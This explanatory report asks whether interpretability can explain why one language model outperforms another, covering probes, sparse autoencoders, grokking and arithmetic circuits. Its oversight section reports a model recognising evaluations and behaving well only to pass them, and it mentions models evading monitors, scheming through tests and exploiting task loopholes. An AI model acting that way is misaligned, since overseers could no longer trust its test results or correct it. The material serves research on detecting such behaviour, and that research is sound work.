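# Can looking inside AI models explain why one is more capable than another?

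## What would count as explaining why one model is more capable than another?

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. Developers choose a general design, a neural network, which chains together an enormous number of simple arithmetical steps. They then run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the network until it predicts text well. Nobody writes the rules the model uses to answer a question. Some models can add long numbers correctly, write working software or solve research problems in mathematics, while others with much the same design cannot.

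Developers mostly know only how they trained a model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that in nearly all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that training produces. Interpretability researchers try to close this gap by studying what the numbers inside a model represent and compute. They can sometimes explain how a model does one particular thing. Explaining why one model can do more than another is harder, and it requires a standard for what would count as an explanation.

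### How a language model turns text into a prediction

A model's weights, or parameters, are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. A large model has billions or trillions of them, and they start out random. During training, the model predicts the next word in a snippet of text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely. This repeats trillions of times. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, Martin Wattenberg of Harvard University compares the process to growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without having any idea how the plant works.

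Loss is the measure of prediction error that training reduces. For a language model, it is usually the average of −log *p* over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token that came next. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, the loss on that token is about 0.11; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as model size, training data or computation grows, and a formula fitted to that curve is called a scaling law. Developers use scaling laws to forecast a model's loss before training it.

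A scaling law doesn't describe what a model computes, and because loss is an average, an ability that is rarely needed may barely affect it. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), a study of small models trained to do arithmetic, reports that the longest chains of carries occur in about three in ten thousand ten-digit sums. A model that got all of those sums wrong and no others would still score 99.97%.

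Once training is over, the model treats every prompt in the same way. It splits the text into tokens and replaces each token with a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, for instance from a name to a later pronoun. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Neither component overwrites the vector it receives; each adds its own output to it. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a layer with two equations, which in simplified notation read:

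*x*′ = *x* + Attention(*x*)

*x*″ = *x*′ + MLP(*x*′)

Here *x* is the set of vectors entering the layer and *x*″ is the set leaving it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt, so they vary with the prompt, while the weights stay the same. Anyone with a copy of the model can record and change both. Ablation means removing or neutralising part of a model to see what depends on it. A researcher sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and checks which answers go wrong. In activation patching, researchers record activations while the model processes one prompt and insert them while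 it processes another.

### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron is a single unit in a model whose activation researchers can read directly. Early researchers looked for neurons that each stood for one thing, but many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives an example of how this could happen: neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean *cat*, neurons 1 and 3 mean *chair*, and neurons 2 and 3 mean *bread*. A hundred neurons would allow 4,950 such pairs. Because the meaning in such cases depends on the combination of neurons, researchers prefer to speak of features. A feature is a property of the input or task that a model represents, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons.

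Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions, which makes them interfere with each other. In the example, if *cat* and *chair* come up together, all three neurons fire, so the pattern for *bread* is also present. Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons with several meanings arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

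To find features, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. They have to choose the property beforehand, and a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large list of features without researchers specifying them in advance. It is trained to reconstruct each activation as a combination of a few of those features. A circuit is a set of connected features and components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

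### Recipe, behaviour and mechanism

One way to explain why model B is better than model A is to give the recipe, meaning whatever went into B but not into A, such as more computation, more data or further training. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it credited years of work on pretraining (the long phase of text prediction), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and alignment (training a model towards what people intend). A recipe is a causal explanation of a sort, since a developer who follows it again should get another good model, but it leaves out what each ingredient did.

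Quirke and colleagues give a small-scale example of how a recipe can be useful without explaining why it works. They started with a one-layer model that made mistakes with carries. Adding attention heads to that layer did not lower the loss. More practice on hard carries sped up training but did not lower the loss either. A two-layer model failed with two heads per layer but worked with three.

A behavioural answer lists the tasks that B passes and A fails. Such lists can be very informative when the tests are detailed enough. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in written text. A single score for counting would have hidden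 this difference. But behavioural tests can't show how a model reaches its answers, because many different internal procedures could give the same answers on any finite set of questions.

The mechanism is what B computes that A does not. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives the right type of account for a single ability. It reports that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a generalised helix, a curve like a coiled spring. To add *a* and *b*, the models manipulate the helices for the two numbers to produce the helix for their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm, because it is much like turning a clock hand by one angle and then by another. They checked the account by intervening on the models' activations. It explains how these models add, but to explain why one adds better than another, someone would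 have to show that the helix, or the step that reads it, is missing or faulty in the weaker model.

Neuroscience sorted explanations in a similar way long before language models. In 1982 David Marr proposed three levels for understanding any information-processing system. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and why its solution is the right one, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps, and the implementation level covers the physical parts. Marr's own example was a cash register. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, lists its three levels as the laws of addition (the order of the goods does not change the bill), the routine of adding the lowest digits first and carrying, and the wires and transistors.

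Here, a mechanism includes both Marr's algorithmic and implementation levels. Behaviour is evidence about all three of his levels but is not one of them. The recipe is not part of Marr's account of the finished system, because it concerns how the system was made. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, distinguish the recipe from the finished system. Earlier authors had applied Marr's scheme to the learning process of a network that learned to act by reward. The problem was to choose the actions that earn the most reward, the algorithm was the learning rule, and the implementation was the software and its settings. None of this describes what the trained network represents. Davies and Khakzar argue that, without interpretability, the scheme yields only a trivial description of the trained network, in which the algorithm is all of the network's arithmetic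 in order.

The computational level often doesn't help when comparing two language models, since both learned to do the same thing, predict the next token. They must differ in how, and how well, they do it. The choice between the two lower levels affects how many models an explanation applies to. Quirke and colleagues analysed 46 small arithmetic models, of which 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. All 27 of the accurate models that could add contained the same subtasks in the same logical order, but the attention head that did a given subtask varied from model to model. An explanation that names the subtask therefore applies to all 27, while one that names a the head applies to only one model.

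### What a capability gap includes

A capability gap is the difference between two models in measured performance over a stated range of tasks. (Whether performance on many tasks reflects one general factor is a separate question.) Measured performance depends on the harness as well as the model's weights. The harness is the software that gives the model its task, carries out its actions and controls how much of the earlier exchange it receives again.

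ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the organisation ARC Prize, is a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, all of which people can solve. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model. The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The higher score came from a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The two runs also used different reasoning settings, but that doesn't explain the gap, because at the maximum setting the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the other.

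OpenAI had already found something similar with an older model. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model repeatedly had to work out each game from scratch. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra two months later point the same way, which makes the effect hard to dismiss.

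The weights were identical in both of Astra's runs, so comparing them would not reveal the source of the extra 37 points. The model's input at each move differed between the runs, which changed its activations.

Time spent reasoning can matter as much. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at the low reasoning setting, 38.6% at medium, 54.8% at high and 62.7% at maximum. More reasoning did not always help, since Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, better than at low. In the other harness, the setting made little difference, with every score between 96.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, where the model could write and run code. There it built a maze solver for one game, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize counts this result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

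Ku and colleagues borrow a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what shows up in a given test. A low score may reflect the test more than the model. Barez and colleagues add that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent. So anyone reporting a gap between two models should also report the harness, the tools and how much reasoning the models were allowed. Holding these conditions equal does not settle everything, because the same harness may suit one model better than another, and skill at using notes or tools itself comes from the weights. But the difference that remains under equal conditions is the part that an analysis of internals might explain.

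### Four tests and an invented pair of models

To explain a capability gap by mechanism, researchers should be able to locate the internal difference between the two models, remove it from the stronger one, add it to the weaker one, and predict the gap in a new pair. These four tests are this report's own, not an agreed standard in the field. They resemble Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to achieve practical goals with it.

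Two models, A and B, might perform alike on everything except long addition. Asked for 4997 + 2006, B answers 7003 and A answers 6903. The units add up to 13, and A carries the 1 into the tens correctly. The tens digits are 9 and 0, as are the hundreds digits, so each of these columns produces a carry only if it receives one. A does not carry the 1 from the tens into the hundreds.

To locate the difference, a researcher looks in B for activations that track whether a carry will arrive from any distance, and checks that A has nothing equivalent. Probes and sparse autoencoders can help, and so can model diffing, which directly compares two models' internals to find what one has that the other lacks. Any two models differ in a vast number of weights, so the researcher has to find a difference that would enable B to get these sums right.

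Such a finding exists for a real pair of models much like the invented one. The one-layer model that Quirke and colleagues started from was 99% accurate but answered 901 to 555 + 446, the same kind of mistake as A's. It recorded only whether each pair of digits produced a carry by itself. The accurate two-layer models instead sort the pairs into three groups: sums of ten or more, which carry; sums of eight or less, which don't; and sums of nine, which are uncertain and carry only if the column below does. In 4997 + 2006, the units carry and the tens and hundreds are uncertain, so both of those carry too, and the thousands digit becomes 7.

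**Remove.** The researcher now ablates the located part of B. B should then make A's mistake, answering 6903, and do everything else as before. Ablating an equal number of randomly chosen parts should not have this effect. It is not enough for B to do worse, because damage almost anywhere can make a model do worse.

A negative result is hard to interpret because other components can take over the work of a part that researchers have switched off, which Quanta Magazine describes as "emergent self-repair". Quirke and colleagues found that no single component of their models was necessary for the carry, but switching off components of the same type together did cause damage. In a five-digit model, they also kept 48 of the 152 components and replaced the output of the rest with averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept 48 components at random. With a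 harsher replacement the figure fell to 62%, so the circuit they located performs most of the computation but perhaps not all of it.

The researcher can also add the mechanism to A, without training A on long sums, and A should then answer 7003. This test is much more demanding than removal, because the new part must receive its inputs in the same form as in B, and A's later layers must be able to use its output. If A has only one layer, there may be no place to put the mechanism.

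The closest Quirke and colleagues came to transplanting an ability was copying the weights of an accurate addition model into a larger, untrained model, which they then trained on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. Most of these models soon became accurate at both. But the copied weights had to change during training. When the researchers reset them to their original values every hundred steps, accuracy dropped. Since the training also included addition, the experiment shows that a new model can reuse the copied circuit, but not that the transplant itself supplies the ability.

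The researcher inspects the internals of two new models, C and D, before anyone has tested them on addition, and **predicts** which will do better and on which sums. This guards against an explanation made up to fit a known result. All 27 accurate adders shared one algorithm, which is encouraging, but those models were already known to be accurate. A real prediction would require sorting unfamiliar models, including bad ones, by their internals alone.

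An account that passes only the first two tests identifies something B needs, which may be only one of several things A lacks. The invented pair is also easier to explain than most real pairs would be. It involves a single ability, every question has a known right answer, and there is a textbook method to compare against. Two commercial models may differ on thousands of tasks at once, and nobody has written down a correct procedure for most of them.

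### Which pairs researchers can study

All four tests require access to the weights. Ku and colleagues note that for many leading systems, neither the weights nor the training data are available outside the companies that made them. Outsiders can study only how these systems behave and what the companies publish about how they made them. ARC Prize could run Astra under several harnesses without access to its weights, but only OpenAI could try to ablate part of it.

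Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and study, often as a family in several sizes. Some also release checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI are a widely used example. Researchers can use these releases to compare models of different sizes, earlier and later checkpoints from one training run, and models before and after further training.

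Some pairs are easier to compare than others. Two checkpoints from one training run have the same neurons in the same places, so a researcher can follow each weight from one to the other. The neurons in a small model have no such counterparts in a large one, so the researcher has to compare features or algorithms instead.

Because of these limits, outside researchers do most of their detailed work on models much weaker than the strongest ones, and the results may not carry over. Quirke and colleagues don't claim that their findings about small addition models apply to commercial systems. Anthropic's researchers, who had access to the internals of their company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, found that it adds differently, using both lookup tables and rough estimates of magnitude.

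## How does understanding a model differ from overseeing it?

Many researchers study model internals for safety, so that they can catch and stop a model that deceives its users or helps someone build a weapon. This is oversight, which means detecting, preventing or correcting unwanted behaviour. Explaining why one model is more capable than another belongs to a separate aim, understanding. The two aims share many tools, so it is easy to mistake success at one for success at the other.

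Overseeing a model requires a signal with known error rates. For example, people who use an alarm to detect harmful requests need to know how often it misses them and how often it flags harmless ones, but they don't need to know why it works. To understand the model, researchers need an explanation of its computation that holds beyond the cases they have tested.

Researchers can succeed at understanding a model without getting better at overseeing it, and vice versa. The discovery that some language models add numbers using a helix helps researchers understand those models, but it doesn't give an overseer a way to detect problems. Neel Nanda, who runs the team at Google DeepMind that studies model internals, described an opposite case to the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2025. Researchers had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When someone asked it how to get to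 the tower, it gave train directions to Rome, as if the new fact had replaced the old one. But later tests found strange errors. When someone wrote "I love the Eiffel Tower" and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered Rome. According to Nanda, the edit left the old fact in place and added a new one so strong that it drowned out everything else.

The edit worked as intended on the questions its makers first tried, but the obvious explanation of how it worked was wrong. Nanda points out that the difference between removing a fact and suppressing it matters when the fact is dangerous. A developer may believe it has removed a model's knowledge of bioweapons when it has only suppressed that knowledge, and someone with a copy of the weights can undo the suppression fairly easily.

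### Judging an alarm by its record

Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests, one of which is harmful. A probe catches 99% of harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. It will almost certainly flag the harmful request, along with about 10 of the 999 harmless ones. That makes about 11 flagged requests, of which about 9% are harmful. If *p* is the share of all requests that are harmful, *h* the share of harmful requests the probe catches and *f* the share of harmless requests it flags, then:

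share of flagged requests that are harmful = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Although about 9% of the flagged requests are harmful, the probe leaves a human reviewer with 11 requests to read instead of 1,000. The probe's owner can also use the formula to see what to improve. Raising *h* from 99% to 100% barely changes that percentage, while cutting *f* from 1% to 0.1% raises it to about 50%.

All of this depends only on the probe's record with labelled examples. The owner can decide whether the probe is good enough, and compare it with a rival, without knowing why it works. But the record comes from past cases, so if users find a new way to phrase harmful requests, *h* may fall without anyone noticing. A model trained against a monitor may also learn to evade it.

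### Probes against sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two ways of building such an alarm from a model's activations. One was a linear probe, which computes a score

*s* = *w* · *x* + *b*

where *x* is the vector of activations and *w* and *b* are numbers learned from labelled examples. If *s* is above a threshold, the probe calls the prompt harmful. The other method ran the activations through a sparse autoencoder first and based the decision on one or a few of its features.

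The team had spent much of the previous year on sparse autoencoders and expected them to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use every number in *x*, so it can easily learn accidental patterns in its training examples. If the features of a sparse autoencoder match the concepts the model uses, a probe limited to a few of them should detect harmful intent and little else.

The researchers took harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They added jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying, to some of the harmful prompts. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones that asked only how many words a dangerous request contained. They labeled each prompt by what the user was trying to do, regardless of whether the model would have complied.

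This gave 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless disguises that had not appeared in training. The researchers read activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open-weight chat model from Google.

The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 in both training and validation, and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. At 0.999, a typical harmful prompt outscores all but about one in a thousand harmless ones.

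The sparse autoencoders did worse. A single feature could not separate even the training examples properly. A probe using about 20 features did well in training and validation but noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The researchers also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. Its score was about 0.002 lower in validation but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts, so the reconstruction had lost information the probe needed for those prompts.

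Sparse autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated the two sets responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. The team removed this difference and others like it, which probably helped the linear probe too.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could expose such accidental patterns about as well as sparse autoencoders. They also found that sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods on some individual datasets, but that adding them to a combination of those methods brought no consistent gain. Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects that such comparisons mostly use clean labels and test data that closely resembles the training data, and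 so may understate what sparse autoencoders can do in practice. This objection applies only partly to Smith and colleagues, who tested on new datasets and new jailbreaks.

The linear probe was nearly perfect on the test prompts, but Smith and colleagues could not say why it did so well or what it detects. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many other concepts. Or the concept may exist and the autoencoder may have failed to learn it. The autoencoder may also represent accidental patterns as readily as meaningful ones. The researchers suspect a mixture of such causes.

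### The case for partial understanding

In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues announced a change of strategy in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but would now work on whatever seemed most likely to help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They recommended that each project have a proxy task, which researchers can measure on today's models and which stands in for a problem they expect with future ones. Researchers should try the simplest methods first and invent new ones only when those fail.

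*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes an example from Anthropic. When the company ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour was 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers then recorded the model's activations on one prompt about being in a test and another about talking to a real user. The difference between the two sets of activations gave them a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. After they subtracted this vector, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

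The researchers only partly understood what was happening inside the model, but they still learned from the fix that their tests had been too optimistic. The 8% figure is hard to interpret on its own, though, because subtracting the vector might have made the model worse in some way unrelated to whether it recognised a test. Google DeepMind treats ruling out such side effects as a central difficulty of this kind of work, and doing so requires some understanding of what the vector does.

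The team also argues that complete reverse-engineering is out of reach for now. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations with a substantial error that shows no sign of disappearing. Models compensate for parts that researchers have switched off. Models also now use long chains of reasoning and outside tools, so a full account would have to cover much more than a single prediction. Nanda says his team kept improving the accuracy of its sparse autoencoders' reconstructions during the first half of 2024, but that this taught him little about whether the autoencoders were useful.

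He says sparse autoencoders do worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, but work well when researchers don't know what is going on and need ideas. Capability gaps are the second kind of problem, because nobody knows beforehand what the stronger model has that the weaker one lacks. The disappointing results on harmful intent are therefore weaker evidence about whether sparse autoencoders can help explain capability gaps than about whether they are good for monitoring.

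Understanding still has a place in the pragmatic programme. A proxy task can be a prediction that would fail if the researchers' explanation were wrong. Google DeepMind's example is the claim that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If the claim is right, ablating that direction should make the model comply. The team adds that people who want scientific understanding for its own sake also need to test their ideas on objective tasks. The team does reject the assumption that safety has to wait for a complete account. Nanda had already told Wiblin that even a moderately reliable way of finding deceptive models would be extremely useful, provided developers combined it with other safeguards.

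*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the compromise is unstable. It says that if a field scores understanding and successful interventions separately, its researchers will end up caring only about the interventions. Its example is a tool that describes a model's activations in words. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and the tool may invent thoughts the model never had. The harmful-intent probe gives the essay some support. The probe did better than sparse autoencoders, and the team chose to put less effort into the autoencoders even though it had not found out why they did worse.

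### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay that gives his own opinion rather than his team's. He first argues that a full account of a model's mechanisms would help with diagnosis, much as a debugger helps programmers. Programmers often look for a fault by making a program print a few values as it runs, but each attempt reveals little and the picture that builds up can be misleading. A debugger lets them pause the program and inspect everything, and they often find that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao expects a full account to be especially helpful when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour. For example, a model that is scheming may answer every test question the same way as one that is not.

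Gao also argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers should look for knowledge that carries over. He compares a safety method that works for unknown reasons to changing a program's settings at random until a fault goes away. The fault may return after the next update. If developers know why a method works, they can tell which changes would break it. His concern applies to the harmful-intent probe, whose score of 0.999 is for one layer of one model. Anyone who wants the same alarm for a new model has to train and test the probe again.

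Gao also rejects the idea that ambitious research has no way to measure progress, and he proposes two kinds of test:

- For features, researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, use the explanation to predict its activations, and put the predictions into the model in place of the real values. If the explanation is good, the model should perform as well as before.
- For circuits, they can use a procedure called causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the proposed circuit implies that the swap should make no difference. Again, performance should hold up.

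Gao says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of this kind that he and his colleagues can think of. Researchers therefore use weaker tests and have little reason to adopt stricter ones, because a stricter test makes their next paper look less impressive. He wants the field to reward rigour more.

Gao takes a score of zero as evidence that the field has hard targets to aim for, but a sceptic could take it as evidence that the goal is very far away. The score can't settle this because it doesn't show how close a method came. Gao points instead to his team's recent work on sparse circuits, which he thinks could lead to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. He concedes that completely understanding neural networks may be impossible.

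A reply to his essay says that it is, because no person could hold all of a model's detail in mind. It also argues that researchers who settle for explanations merely better supported than others are already doing pragmatic interpretability.

The two programmes differ most in what counts as progress and how long it can take. Google DeepMind wants results on tasks that matter for safety, preferably within about ten years, and it gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives within two to five years. Gao would count a more faithful explanation of a small model as progress even if it had no immediate use. If AGI is close, the work he describes may come too late to make it safer. But the delay would not make the work any less likely to explain capability gaps, since an explanation of today's models would be just as correct if it came late.

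### An MRI for models

In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known public case for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which compares the goal to an MRI scan. Developers would scan a model for problems, treat them with further training, and scan again to see whether the treatment had worked. Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

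Amodei supports this with an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to find out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Because the fault was planted, the exercise doesn't show that the same tools would find one that arose by itself. Amodei also says that much remains to be done. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

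The MRI would mainly serve oversight. A doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing how the brain produces speech, and most of the problems on Amodei's list, such as deception, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks, call for the same kind of detection. However, he also wants the scan to reveal the "cognitive strengths and weaknesses of the model as a whole", which is closely related to capability gaps. A scan that identified a new model's weaknesses before anyone had tested it would pass one of the four tests, predicting the gap in a new pair of models. But it could do so by matching patterns found in earlier models, without explaining how any of them work.

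### Which aim needs an explanation of capability gaps?

Oversight usually doesn't require an explanation of why one model is more capable than another. If probes for harmful intent worked equally well on a strong model and a weak one, they would show that both models represent something related to harm, but not why one of them writes better software. By the four tests, a probe only partly locates a difference, since the model may not use the information the probe reads. A steering vector can change what a model does, but the computation that produced the original behaviour may remain unknown.

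Understanding models, unlike overseeing them, requires explaining why one is more capable than another, but researchers who want to understand models do not all ask the same questions. Barez and colleagues divide the field into six research orientations, including the pragmatic and ambitious programmes. The table simplifies their descriptions.

| Orientation | Main aim | How researchers judge success | Expected time to impact |
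|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Safety measures that work without complete understanding | Performance on proxy tasks | Short |
| Ambitious | A complete causal account of the model | Faithful explanations that can reproduce what the model does | Long |
| Developmental | How representations and abilities form during training | Signs of sudden change in training that coincide with new mechanisms | Long |
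| Across time | Predicting and controlling future behaviour through training | Accurate forecasts and effective interventions | Medium |
| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | Agreement between a model's reports and its mechanisms | Medium |
| Automated | Analysis of internals on a large scale by AI and other software | Coverage, scalability, robustness and faithfulness | Short |

Barez and colleagues recommend the developmental orientation to people who want to explain how capabilities develop. Researchers who take this approach compare checkpoints from a training run to see when a mechanism appears and what came before it. One of their tools, the local learning coefficient, measures a model's effective complexity. It can distinguish two models with the same loss, which a scaling law cannot. But Barez and colleagues rate this orientation low on scalability, and it depends on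 checkpoints that are hard to obtain.

The ambitious and across-time orientations are also relevant to capability gaps. The ambitious orientation would supply the mechanisms to compare. The goal of the across-time orientation is to forecast, before training ends, what a model will be like. Like a scaling law, such a forecast could be accurate without identifying any mechanism.

Oversight does depend on knowledge of capabilities when the worry is about what a model can do. For example, a developer may need to know whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and behavioural tests alone can't rule that out. Amodei hopes that looking inside models will eventually let researchers describe the dangerous knowledge they contain. If researchers knew which internal difference gives one model such an ability but not another, they could look for that difference in the next model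 before its release.

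## Has the appearance of an ability ever been fully explained in a small model?

The strongest attempts compare two checkpoints of one network, saved before and after it acquired an ability, so every difference between them comes from the training in between. Researchers have made the most progress with a small transformer that learned a kind of addition, and with attention heads that repeat patterns from earlier in a text.

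### Adding on a circle

For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. This means subtracting 113 from any sum that reaches it, so numbers wrap round as the hours do on a clock, and 50 + 80 gives 17. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

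The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method the network had learned. It places the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle, so that adding two numbers becomes adding two angles, and it does this on five circles at once. On a circle with frequency *k*, the number *n* sits at the angle 2π*kn*/113, and the network stores that position as a cosine and a sine. Its attention and MLP layers combine the positions of the two inputs using the identity

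cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

and the matching one for sines. The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score, which in simplified form is

score(*c*) = Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

where the sum runs over the five frequencies, *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If *c* is correct, *a* + *b* − *c* is either 0 or 113. Every angle is then a whole number of turns, and every cosine equals 1. For 50 + 80, the terms for three candidate answers are:

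| Answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The row for 25 shows why the network needs several circles. The answer 25 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the right answer, but its scores at the other frequencies lower its total. The real network gives some circles more weight than others, but the right answer still scores highest.

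A weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When the researchers removed the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the cosines and sines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

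*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as a shift from rote memorisation to principled understanding. The principle is narrow, since this network can only add modulo 113.

### What happened before the test scores rose

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the network's method, they looked for it in earlier checkpoints using two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the network's output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when only those five are removed. A network that relies on memory should have a high restricted loss and a low excluded loss, and one that relies on the circles should have the reverse.

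For the first 1,400 epochs, the network only memorised. From then until about epoch 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was shifting from memory to the circles. Its ordinary loss on both training and test sums hardly changed during this time. The test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost its memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other mathematical operations, explains that the drop was delayed because the memorised solution had been adding noise that spoiled the results of the general one.

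The ability appeared suddenly in test accuracy, although its mechanism had been forming for about 8,000 epochs. The shift seems to depend on weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every training step. The circular method needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do, so weight decay pushes the network towards it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never generalised in this way. With enough training data, the loss on training and test sums fell together, with no delay.

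### Clocks and pizzas

The method Nanda and colleagues found is the "Clock" algorithm, which is related to the one Kantamneni and Tegmark later reported in language models. But a network can add perfectly without it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two networks to add modulo 59. One was an ordinary one-layer transformer, and the other had attention that was fixed regardless of the input. Both placed the numbers on circles, but only the ordinary transformer used the Clock algorithm.

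The other network used what Zhong and colleagues call the "Pizza" algorithm. It takes the average of the two input positions, which is a point inside the circle, halfway between them. For all pairs with the same sum, these midpoints lie on one line through the centre. The network therefore only has to work out which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. For a single circle with *w* = 2π*k*/59, the two methods give these scores:

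clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

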